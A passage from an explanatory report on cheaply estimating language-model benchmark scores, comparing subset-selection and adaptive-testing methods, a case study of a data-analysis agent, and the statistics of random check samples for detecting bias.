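| Method | Error, Llama included | Error, Llama excluded | Kendall's tau, included | Kendall's tau, excluded |
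|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.525 | 0.388 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.8 | 6.4 | 0.526 | 0.505 |
| TailoredBench | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.704 | 0.634 |

TailoredBench did best in both cases. Without the family, Anchor Points kept its accuracy on scores but got much worse at ranking, while tinyBenchmarks did the opposite.

Selecting similar models can't help if no historical model has the new model's abilities, because an item that none of them has solved is unsolved in any selection of them. TailoredBench would still tend to put these items in one group and give the new model credit for nearly all or nearly none of them. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, suggests that methods based on item content may be more robust when models change, because they rely less on past results. A weakness of those methods is that items with very different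 wording may test the same ability.

### An agent that changed gradually

Developers who keep revising one system face smaller jumps, as in She and Lin's study of Meta's data-analysis agent. The 287 runs for fitting came from the first 28 days and the 287 for testing from the next 24. Splitting by date is a more realistic test than a random split, because no later version can help predict an earlier one. The table shows the results with about 200 of the 519 questions:

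| Method | Error, points | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 1.79 | 0.957 | 0.829 |
| Fixed questions, chosen by clustering past results | 2.12 | 0.958 | 0.830 |
| Fixed questions, spread over the range of difficulty | 1.40 | 0.972 | 0.859 |
| Adaptive test, one ability | 1.37 | 0.972 | 0.873 |
| Adaptive test, several abilities | 1.03 | 0.982 | 0.894 |
| Reusing stable past results | 4.62 | 0.963 | 0.846 |

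(The two methods with fixed questions use the mixed estimate from tinyBenchmarks.)

The last method skips any question that the agent nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the previous seven days, and fills in the usual result. It had by far the largest error but ranked the runs slightly better than random sampling. Counting a question with an 85% pass rate as a certain pass inflates every run's score by a similar amount, so their order changes little. This method would also be slow to detect a breakthrough, because if the agent learned to solve questions it had been failing all week, the evaluator would keep recording failures for the ones it skipped.

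The adaptive test that measures several abilities was the most accurate, but Meta deployed the fixed set of questions spread over the range of difficulty. Those questions can all run at once, and developers can compare versions question by question. To choose 200 questions, She and Lin sorted all 519 by estimated difficulty, divided them into 200 groups of nearly equal size and took the middle question from each. The hardest questions therefore make up about the same share of the 200 as of the 519, as they would on average in a random sample.

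She and Lin suggest that the agent was mature and changed little from day to day during the study. The method had an error of 1.41 points when fitted to the 14 runs of day 28 alone, and 1.40 when fitted to all 287 earlier runs. These results support reusing past data between small revisions, but they don't test a large jump in ability.

The same questions and estimates were also applied, without refitting, to 299 runs of agents from five other families. With 200 questions, the error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling. In one family of 51 runs, the fixed questions gave more accurate score estimates than random ones (errors of 1.67 points against 1.97) but a less accurate ranking (Spearman correlations of 0.51 against 0.62). These agents used different tools, software and models, but that doesn't mean they were stronger than those in the historical data.

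### Refreshing the historical models

Adding recent strong models to the historical data reduces the problem. If the evaluator runs X on the whole benchmark and adds its row, only 10 items remain that no model in the data has solved. If a later model solves 6 of those, a method that fills them with zeros would underestimate its score by 6 points. Adding strong models also narrows the gap between the newest model and the best historical one, so the regression extrapolates less.

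Adding a model to the historical data requires a full evaluation, and one strong model among a hundred weak ones has little influence on a regression. Updated data also can't cover the next jump in scores. In Anthropic's November 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, so even with both in the historical data, Claude Fable 5.2's score would have been almost twice the previous best. She and Lin recommend refitting after any major change to the model, prompts or tools, or after a sustained shift in results on individual questions. They also recommend running the full benchmark periodically to check how far off the estimates are.

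### A random check sample

The random check described for unpublished scores is also a cheaper way to detect this problem. The evaluator runs the new model on a few random items and compares the results with predictions made without them. If the model has 80% accuracy and the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with its answers, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.35. The standard error is then 5 percentage points for a check on 50 items and 3.5 points for 100 items. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the usual 5% significance level needs about 100 items if the bias is 10 points, 380 if it is 5 points and 2,400 if it is 2 points. A small check can therefore reveal a serious failure, but passing it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

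Sampling the never-solved items separately is more efficient. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have never been solved, and the new model solves 10 of 20 drawn at random from them. It would then solve about half of the 200, which adds 10 points to its score, with a standard error of about 2 points. If the model can solve half of the never-solved items, a random sample of just five has a 97% chance of including at least one that it solves. This check detects only bias from never-solved items, so the evaluator still needs a general random sample to detect other biases.

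An evaluator with a general random sample can correct for the bias, as the weighting estimator and CollabEval do, without first deciding whether it is large enough to matter.
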